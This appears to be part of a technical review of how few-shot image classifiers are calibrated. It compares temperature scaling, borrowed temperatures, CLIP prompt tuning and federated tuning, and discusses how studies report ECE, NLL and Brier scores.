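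Using a single temperature also limits how much more labels can help. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, temperature scaling stopped improving at moderate validation set sizes, while a method that sets a different temperature for each image kept improving as the validation set grew.

A 5-way 1-shot task has only five labeled images, so even 50 labels are a lot in few-shot work. If calibration uses thousands of labels, the setting is no longer few-shot.

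### Borrowing labels from other classes

Few-shot benchmarks usually set some classes aside for validation. An evaluator can build practice tasks from those classes, fit a classifier to each support set, and choose one temperature using the queries from all the tasks. This requires no labels from the new classes, and there can be thousands of queries.

A few-shot task has no validation data of its own, so Chen and Lee (2022), in *Meta-free few-shot learning via representation learning with weight averaging*, tune their classifier on separate validation tasks. The classifier is a logistic regression fitted to the features of a frozen network. They first choose the weight penalty that gives the best accuracy, then the temperature that gives the lowest ECE. They keep the two steps separate because the penalty that is best for accuracy doesn't necessarily give good calibration. On the test classes,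 their reliability diagrams show good calibration after temperature scaling, both for their own method and for three older few-shot methods.

Chen and Lee also tried to do without validation tasks by using a Bayesian classifier that learns its own penalty from the support set. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, it was poorly calibrated and reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for logistic regression. They concluded that if some tuning is unavoidable, a temperature is much easier to tune.

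Zhang and colleagues report ECE before and after recalibration for MetaQDA, which models each new class's features as a Gaussian distribution, using a prior learned from other classes. They also chose the $T$ that gave the lowest ECE on validation tasks. The table shows their results on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, with features from a small four-layer network and from a much larger one.

| Classifier | Small network, before | Small network, after | Large network, before | Large network, after |
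|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7.48% | 2.88% | 36.84% | 2.31% |
| SimpleShot (nearest class average) | 45.81% | 3.35% | 55.68% | 1.80% |
| Gaussian classifier without the learned prior | 26.78% | 4.37% | 18.53% | 1.78% |
| MetaQDA | 2.92% | 0.45% | 15.86% | 0.74% |

MetaQDA has the lowest ECE in every column, but scaling removes much of its lead. On the large network, its lead over SimpleShot shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 1. With one labelled image per class, MetaQDA's ECE falls from 4.32% to 2.33% on the small network and from 30.68% to 2.71% on the large one.

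SimpleShot's very high ECE values suggest underconfidence. Its accuracy with the large network is 80.3%, so overconfidence could account for at most 19.7 points of its ECE. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is only about 25%, when the minimum for five classes is 20%. Its normalised features probably keep the distances, and therefore the logits, too close together. Scaling the logits by a single temperature corrects most of the underconfidence.

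These results show that a temperature can carry over from 16 validation classes to 20 test classes of the same kind of photograph. A hospital that reused a temperature on a new type of scan would be assuming more. For example, a classifier like A might be 80% accurate on the practice tasks but only 60% accurate on the new ones, with the same lead in logits, so a temperature fitted to the practice tasks would leave it overconfident on the new ones.

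| Temperature | Confidence on new tasks | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.40 |
| 2.16, from the practice tasks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 3.34, the best for the new tasks | 0.60 | 0 | 1.23 |

The temperature borrowed from the practice tasks leaves the classifier badly overconfident, but it achieves over 90% of the possible reduction in NLL. Borrowing will probably help if the classifier is overconfident on both the practice tasks and the new tasks, or underconfident on both, but it makes calibration worse if the classifier is overconfident on one set and underconfident on the other.

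### Moving a temperature between class sets in CLIP

For CLIP models that haven't been fine-tuned, temperatures chosen on one dataset transfer well to others. Tu and colleagues chose temperatures using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and applied them to sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where ECE was considerably lower than with no scaling.

They also replaced real calibration images with artificial ones. A language model wrote descriptions of each class, and an image generator turned them into one picture per class. Across four sets of classes, average ECE on sketches fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Generated images are an attractive source of calibration labels for someone who has only the class names, but they have yet to be shown to work for a classifier fitted to a few real images.

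After fine-tuning, a temperature fitted on one set of classes can worsen calibration on another. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the classes of each dataset in two and fine-tuned CLIP on 16 images from each "base" class. They tested it on both the base classes and the "new" classes, for which it had only names. On ImageNet, with the prompt-learning method ProDA, a temperature fitted on the base classes cut ECE on those classes from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised it on the new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%. The model was underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on all classes and made it overconfident on the new ones.

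The failure was less dramatic for CoOp, another prompt-learning method, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Temperature fitted on | ECE on base classes | ECE on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 2.95% | 13.84% |
| Base classes | 2.57% | 12.95% |
| New classes | 13.05% | 7.56% |

Here, no single temperature worked well for both the base classes and the new ones. The temperature fitted on the base classes helped the new classes slightly but left most of their calibration error in place, while one fitted on the new classes left the base classes badly calibrated.

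Wang and colleagues propose an adjustment that needs no labels from the new classes. CLIP represents each class name as a list of numbers, and fine-tuning can push a new class's list away from those of the base classes. The adjustment uses the average distance from the new class to its five nearest base classes, measured before and after fine-tuning. If the distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the logits of every image predicted as that class are multiplied by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, equivalent to a temperature of 1.35. This cut CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84% to 7.00%, slightly better than fitting one temperature on the new classes themselves. It helped much less for methods that were better calibrated to begin with, and for one of them ECE went from 4.36% to 4.32%.

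This evidence doesn't directly undermine the practice tasks Zhang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues tested a single classifier that had learned from images of the base classes but not of the new ones. In a few-shot benchmark, a fresh classifier learns from a support set in every task, so the practice and test tasks have more in common. But a hospital that fine-tunes CLIP on eight skin conditions and later adds a ninth by name is in the situation Wang and colleagues studied, and shouldn't assume its old temperature still works.

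### Leaving temperature scaling out

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, propose a training loss for small datasets and compute every ECE without temperature scaling. They explain that scaling needs a sizeable labelled validation split, which their small-data setting can't supply, and that fitting $T$ on the training images would undermine the comparison.

They are right about the training images, but their case for having no validation split is weaker. They train on 2,000 or 5,000 images, and holding out a hundred of those would be enough to fit a rough temperature. The argument is much stronger for a task with 5 or 25 labels. On miniImageNet with 5,000 training images, training with their loss gives an ECE of 13.2%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary cross-entropy. Without results after temperature scaling, a reader can't tell whether the new loss improves the probabilities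 in a way that a single temperature couldn't.

### Comparing NLL only after scaling

Ashukha and colleagues take the opposite position, that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's best temperature. Otherwise, they argue, differences in temperature can produce practically any ranking. In their clearest example, averaging the predictions of ImageNet ensembles over several altered copies of each test image worsened the log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. Scaling also removed much of the advantage that several Bayesian methods seemed to have over ordinary networks.

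They also needed labelled images to fit the temperature $T$. Holding back training images would have made their networks not comparable with others trained on the full set, so they split the test set instead. They fit $T$ on one half, score the other half, swap the halves, and average the results over five random splits. In a few-shot benchmark that reuses images across tasks, the evaluator should assign images to the two halves before drawing tasks. Otherwise the same image could be used both to fit $T$ and to score the result.

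Fitting $T$ on all the test images and scoring the same images is simpler than splitting the test set, but gives a best-case figure. With thousands of images, fitting one number makes the NLL only slightly too low. The bigger problem is that both methods use test-set labels, which a user with five labelled scans per condition doesn't have.

The main objection to comparing only scaled scores is that the user gets the unscaled classifier, or one with a borrowed temperature, and for that user A's NLL may be 1.21 and B's 1.03. Scaling also raised the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, from above 0.86 to above 0.95, so scaled NLL added less information beyond accuracy.

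Researchers who want to know which method separates the classes better should compare NLLs after temperature scaling, because a poor temperature alone is not a good reason to reject a method. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy should compare the versions they could build. An evaluator can serve both by reporting the NLL without scaling, with a temperature from other classes, and with a temperature from held-out test labels, along with the temperatures themselves. For the classifier whose accuracy fell to 60%, those NLLs would be about 2.40, 1.33 and 1.23. Borrowing a temperature from other classes lowers the NLL by about 1.07, and labels from the new classes could lower it by another 0.10.

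## What few-shot studies show when they report more than accuracy

In several published comparisons, few-shot methods with nearly the same accuracy have very different ECEs or NLLs. Most of these results come from 2020 to 2024 and from older networks, so the patterns matter more today than the exact numbers.

### Transfer learning as the training set grows

Standard transfer learning starts from the weights of a pretrained network and adjusts them to fit the new labels. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) also uses information about how the weights can change without performance on the original images getting much worse. It fits a bell-shaped probability distribution to the pretrained weights to capture these directions of change, then widens the distribution because the new task differs from the old one. This distribution serves as a prior, so fitting penalises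 weights that are unlikely under it. The full Bayesian version draws ten sets of weights that suit both the prior and the new labels, and averages their predictions.

With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, or about 100 per class, standard transfer learning reached 63.2% accuracy. A single network fitted with the learned prior reached 73.2%, and a Bayesian average with the same prior reached 78.4%. A Bayesian average with an uninformative prior, centred on zero, reached 55.1%.

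Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also plotted NLL on the test images, and that last method did better than standard transfer learning, although accuracy alone would have been a reason to drop it. They concluded that standard transfer learning gives badly miscalibrated confidences. That is a reasonable reading, and their reliability diagrams for a smaller network support it. But they give no ECE values and no NLL after temperature scaling, so a reader can't tell how much of the NLL gap scaling would have closed.

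Harvey and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with more careful tuning, and the accuracy gap mostly disappeared. Their standard transfer learning reached 80.9% accuracy with the same number of labels, better than the full Bayesian method in the original paper. They think tuning is the most likely reason, though they couldn't isolate the cause. They also tested a simpler prior, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values equally strongly in every direction.

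The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, each averaged over three training sets.

| Images per class | Standard: accuracy | Standard: NLL | Simple prior: accuracy | Simple prior: NLL | Learned prior: accuracy | Learned prior: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.47 | 20.7% | 2.31 | 15.7% | 2.69 |
| 10 | 56.2% | 1.48 | 56.7% | 1.40 | 58.7% | 1.31 |
| 100 | 80.9% | 0.71 | 81.9% | 0.68 | 83.5% | 0.58 |
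| 1,000 | 93.4% | 0.23 | 94.3% | 0.18 | 93.8% | 0.22 |

A uniform guess among ten classes has an NLL of 2.30. With one image per class, all three methods have a higher average NLL, even though standard transfer learning is right more than twice as often as guessing. The network has learned something, but its probabilities must be miscalibrated, because perfect recalibration would bring the NLL down to 2.30 or below.

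The same thing happens with one image per class on a dataset of 100 aircraft types. Accuracy is between 2.6% and 3.8%, and NLL is between 4.67 and 4.88, compared with 4.61 for a uniform guess.

In this study, the method with the best accuracy usually also has the best NLL. This is true in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and training-set size across the four datasets with accuracy results, where I counted ties as agreement. In the other four combinations, the most accurate method and the method with the best NLL differ in accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. One reason for the agreement may be that Harvey and colleagues chose every method's settings by NLL on held-out images, which would have removed the worst overconfidence from all three methods.

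Their skin-lesion results are more worrying. With 100 labelled images, standard transfer learning had an average AUC of 78%, so it ranked images of a given lesion type above other images fairly well, but its NLL was 1.16. About two-thirds of the images show one type of lesion, so a classifier that predicted the class frequencies for every image would do better, at about 1.00. With 1,000 images, the AUC rose to 85.6% and the NLL fell to 0.90, still not much better than predicting the class frequencies. Class balancing may partly explain this. The paper describes balancing the classes in every training set, and a network trained on equal numbers of each lesion type would give the rare ones too much probability.

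Harvey and colleagues didn't retest the full Bayesian methods, so nobody has checked in this setting whether a less accurate Bayesian average still beats a well-tuned baseline on NLL. I doubt it does, because the original baseline was about 18 points less accurate than it could have been.

### Accurate classifiers with poor calibration in 5-way tasks

Snell and Zemel compared their Bayesian classifier with the main families of few-shot methods on 5-way tasks, using the same small four-layer network for every method. Ke and colleagues later reprinted the ECE values from that comparison alongside results for their own related method. The table gives 5-shot results for some of the methods, first on birds and then for networks trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds.

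| Method | Birds: accuracy | Birds: ECE | New to birds: accuracy | New to birds: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | 79.1% | 0.5% | 55.7% | 0.7% |
| Snell and Zemel | 79.1% | 0.5% | 57.2% | 2.0% |
| Baseline++ | 78.5% | 42.1% | 57.3% | 31.5% |
| RelationNet | 78.2% | 43.8% | 51.8% | 23.4% |
| Prototypical network | 75.9% | 3.4% | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| Matching network | 75.1% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 3.0% |
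| Bayesian MAML | 72.9% | 1.8% | 51.4% | 4.8% |

Baseline++ fits a new classification layer to the support set and applies a softmax to cosine similarities. Its accuracy on birds is within a percentage point of the best methods, and it is narrowly the most accurate when the network has not been trained on birds. Its ECE is among the worst in both tests. Someone who needed only class names could use it, but its confidences would be no use for deciding, with a fixed threshold, which photographs to send to an expert.

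These large ECEs come mainly from underconfidence. Baseline++ gets 21.5% of the bird queries wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 21.5 points of its 42.1-point ECE. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 36%. On the same assumption, RelationNet's is about 34%. A plausible reason is that RelationNet learns to output a score of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If those scores go into a softmax as logits, even perfect scores give a confidence of only 0.40.

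So the poor calibration may be mostly a matter of scale, which a temperature could fix. Ke and colleagues tuned a temperature on validation tasks before computing their own ECE, but copied the older methods' values from Snell and Zemel, who don't describe doing this. An ECE of 42 points would be very surprising after a well-fitted temperature. If the older values are unscaled, the comparison is unfair to Baseline++ and RelationNet and doesn't show that their probabilities would still be bad after the same tuning.

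The differences among the well-calibrated methods are also uncertain, because the bird tasks reuse roughly 3,000 photographs and an ECE of 2% or 3% could be partly chance. In the printed table, Deep Kernel Transfer, another Bayesian method, has the same ECE and maximum calibration error on birds as a plain fine-tuning baseline, to three decimals. That may be a copying error, so I have left both out.

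Snell and Zemel trained an older Bayesian classifier, based on a "logistic softmax", with two different training objectives. One maximised the probability of all the labels in a task together, and the other maximised the probability of the query labels given the support set, which amounts to minimising query NLL. The second objective raised 5-shot accuracy on birds from 74.6% to 78.1% and cut ECE from 37.1% to 2.4%. With one image per class, accuracy was practically the same, at 60.2% and 60.1%.

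### What the Brier score adds when images are damaged

Snell and Zemel also corrupted the support and query images with severe noise or blur, ran 1,000 5-way 5-shot tasks for each dataset, and reported accuracy and Brier scores. Unlike ECE, the Brier score depends on all the class probabilities, and a uniform guess over the five classes gets 0.80.

With Gaussian noise on bird images, Baseline++ fell to 22.6% accuracy and Bayesian MAML to 22.8%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. Their Brier scores, 0.798 and 0.905, reflect a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. Baseline++ gave every class nearly the same probability, while Bayesian MAML still made confident predictions that were usually wrong.

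A second version of Bayesian MAML did even worse with noise. Its ECE on clean miniImageNet images was 1.0%, one of the best in the study, but its Brier score on noisy ones was 1.118, far worse than guessing. Its good calibration on clean images evidently didn't carry over to noisy ones, which matters for a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the test images.

Snell and Zemel's own method didn't always score well either. On blurred miniImageNet images, the version trained on query labels had the second-best accuracy of twelve methods, 39.0%, but only the eighth-best Brier score, 0.780. The prototypical network was two percentage points less accurate but had a better Brier score, 0.737. With Gaussian noise on the same dataset, however, Snell and Zemel's method had the best accuracy and Brier score.

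### Underconfidence after fine-tuning vision transformers

Few-shot classifiers now usually start from much larger pretrained networks. In *Be Confident in What You Know*, Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu (2024) found that one such network was underconfident, although one might expect a large network fitted to a handful of images to be overconfident. They adapted a vision transformer, pretrained on labelled images, to four datasets with 1 to 20 images per class, and scored it on the standard test sets. The table shows results for visual prompt tuning, which freezes the network and learns some extra input vectors and a new classification layer.

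| Images per class | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE | Food: accuracy | Food: ECE | Flowers: accuracy | Flowers: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 39.3% | 35.7% | 26.3% | 88.2% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 51.7% | 65.6% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 82.6% | 48.7% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 98.4% | 42.5% |

Accuracy improves steadily with more labels, but ECE gets worse on two of the three datasets. On the food images, average confidence probably rose from about 9% to 29% as labels per class increased from 1 to 20, but accuracy rose by nearly twice as much, so the gap between them widened. Two other fine-tuning methods had the same problem on CIFAR-100.

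Pandey and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the adapted network giving too little weight to what it learned in pre-training. To study this, they replaced the softmax with an "evidential" output, which gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence, adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total. With 100 classes, the added ones contribute 100 to the total, so even a class with all the evidence needs 890 units to reach a confidence of 0.9. It isn't surprising, then, that the evidential version was even less confident. At 20 images per class on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 83.1% and its ECE was 78.2%, which implies an average confidence of about 5%.

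The remedy replaces the added ones with amounts that grow with the evidence, which widens the gaps between classes but keeps their order. This cut the ECE from 78.2% to 3.1% without changing any predicted class, so accuracy stayed the same.

They also combine several such models into an ensemble, and compare everything with ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ECE, 1 image per class | 2 images | 5 images | 10 images |
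|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3% | 49.4% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 9.2% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Adjusted evidential model | 7.7% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Ensemble of adjusted models | 6.7% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

In this table, temperature scaling removes more than 90% of the ECE with 5 or 10 images per class and does about as well as the adjusted single model, although the paper says that existing calibration techniques are less effective against underconfidence. The ensemble has the lowest ECE throughout and is also more accurate, by 3.3 percentage points at 5 images per class. Both the temperature and the strength of the adjustment still have to be chosen, and someone with one labelled image per class has no spare labels for choosing them.

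The main results don't include NLL, and here that may make the problem look worse than it is. On the flowers with one image per class, if the network gave every image a confidence of 0.27 and split the rest equally among the other 101 classes, its NLL would be about 1.73. A uniform guess gets 4.62, and recalibration could lower the network's NLL to 0.91. Classifier A, with an ECE of only 19%, was much closer to its guessing baseline. Even with an ECE of 61%, the probabilities can still be quite informative if the error comes from underconfidence.

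### The direction of the error in tuned CLIP models

The direction of a tuned CLIP model's calibration error depends on whether it saw images of the classes during tuning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ProDA was underconfident on the ImageNet classes it was tuned on. CoOp must have been substantially overconfident on new classes, because lowering its confidence there roughly halved its ECE. Measuring only accuracy on the tuned classes would have missed both problems.

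*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) also looks for ways to reduce overconfidence while keeping the tuned model adaptable. Lowering all confidences could worsen calibration on the tuned classes, so an evaluator should report average confidence minus accuracy separately for tuned and untuned classes. A single ECE over both groups could be low because opposite calibration errors cancel within bins.

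Calibration can differ greatly between experiments that use the same tuning method. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* reports an accuracy of 80.9% and an ECE of 1.45% for visual prompt tuning with CLIP on CIFAR-100. With Pandey and colleagues' vision transformer and 20 images per class, the method gave 82.6% and 48.7%. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of training data, but the difference in classifiers seems especially relevant. CLIP already has a classifier made from the class names, and it learned a scale for its logits in pre-training. The vision transformer needs a new classification layer, and a few labels may not be enough to push that layer's logits far apart.

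*BayesAdapter* (2024) adds a small module on top of a frozen CLIP network and averages over many plausible settings of that module instead of using only the best one. The paper reports competitive accuracy, better calibration and better selective classification, where the classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure. Selective classification is a useful test because it resembles how a hospital would use the confidences.

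### CLIP trained by many clients

The 2025 federated CLIP study covers the case where training images are spread over many organisations that can't share them. In federated learning, each client fits the model to its own images and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. The study compares prompt tuning with methods that change the inside of the network, such as LoRA and its variant DoRA.

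Its most relevant test for few-shot work uses 16 images per class across ten clients, on five datasets, with some classes held out of training. PromptFL, the federated version of CoOp, had an accuracy of 83.0% and an ECE of 4.11%, while DoRA had 86.4% and 3.70%. FedOTP, another prompt method, did much worse, with 29.5% and 21.9%. Accuracy and ECE rank these three methods in the same order.

Accuracy is less informative in a test where clients hold different styles of image, such as sketches and photographs. PromptFL and FedOTP had almost the same accuracy, 91.3% and 91.1%, but their ECEs were 2.87% and 9.34%. DoRA did better than both on each measure, with 93.1% accuracy and an ECE of 1.88%.

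The study claims that federated training itself damages calibration. On CIFAR-100, CoOp's ECE rose from 1.93% with all the data in one place to 9.27% with 100 clients, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.4%. But the federated ECE is an average over clients, and averaging over small test sets inflates ECE. If the 10,000 test images are divided among the 100 clients, each has about 100. I estimate that, with ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would then get an average ECE of roughly 8% at 72% accuracy and 6% or 7% at 84% accuracy. LoRA, with 83.7% accuracy, got 6.70%.

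Much of the apparent damage could therefore be noise. That would also explain why training losses designed to improve calibration barely changed these numbers. One such loss lowered LoRA's ECE only from 6.70% to 6.64%. Pooling the clients' predictions before computing ECE would show how much of the damage is noise. The comparison across image styles is less affected because it has only two clients per style, and so probably many more test images per client.

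VeRA, a relative of LoRA, has an accuracy of 72.8% on CIFAR-100 in one table and 81.0% in another that seems to use the same setup. This discrepancy is unexplained, so I wouldn't put much weight on small differences between methods in this study.

### How often NLL is missing

The table shows which scores each study reports for its main comparisons. It includes Bauer and colleagues' 2017 paper, described at the start, because that paper reported all three scores.

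| Study | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues, 2017 | yes | plotted | plotted |
| Snell and Zemel, 2020 | yes | in figures | no |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2022 | yes | no | plotted |
| Ke and colleagues, 2023 | yes | yes | no |
| Harvey and colleagues, 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| Pandey and colleagues, 2024 | yes | yes | no |
| Federated CLIP, 2025 | yes | yes | no |

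Four of the seven papers omit NLL from their main results. This count can't show how common the omission is across the field, because the seven are not a random sample and papers that report calibration at all are probably more careful than most.

On birds, Snell and Zemel's method and Ke and colleagues' method both have 79.1% accuracy and 0.5% ECE, but without their negative log-likelihoods a reader can't tell whether their probabilities are equally good. One method may be better at separating easy images from hard ones, which neither accuracy nor ECE measures.

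A missing ECE causes a different problem. With 100 images per class on CIFAR-10, Harvey and colleagues' standard method has an accuracy of 80.9% and an NLL of 0.71. A calibrated classifier with the same accuracy would get an NLL of 0.91 if it gave every prediction the same confidence and split the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. The network's probabilities must therefore carry some information about which images are hard or which wrong classes are plausible. But accuracy and NLL alone don't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident, so a user who wanted to correct its confidences wouldn't know whether to raise or lower them.

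None of these studies gives numerical values for all three scores on the same few-shot classifiers. Bauer and colleagues come closest, but their ECE and log-likelihood have to be read from curves. Snell and Zemel have published the code for their experiments, so anyone who reruns them could also compute the NLL.
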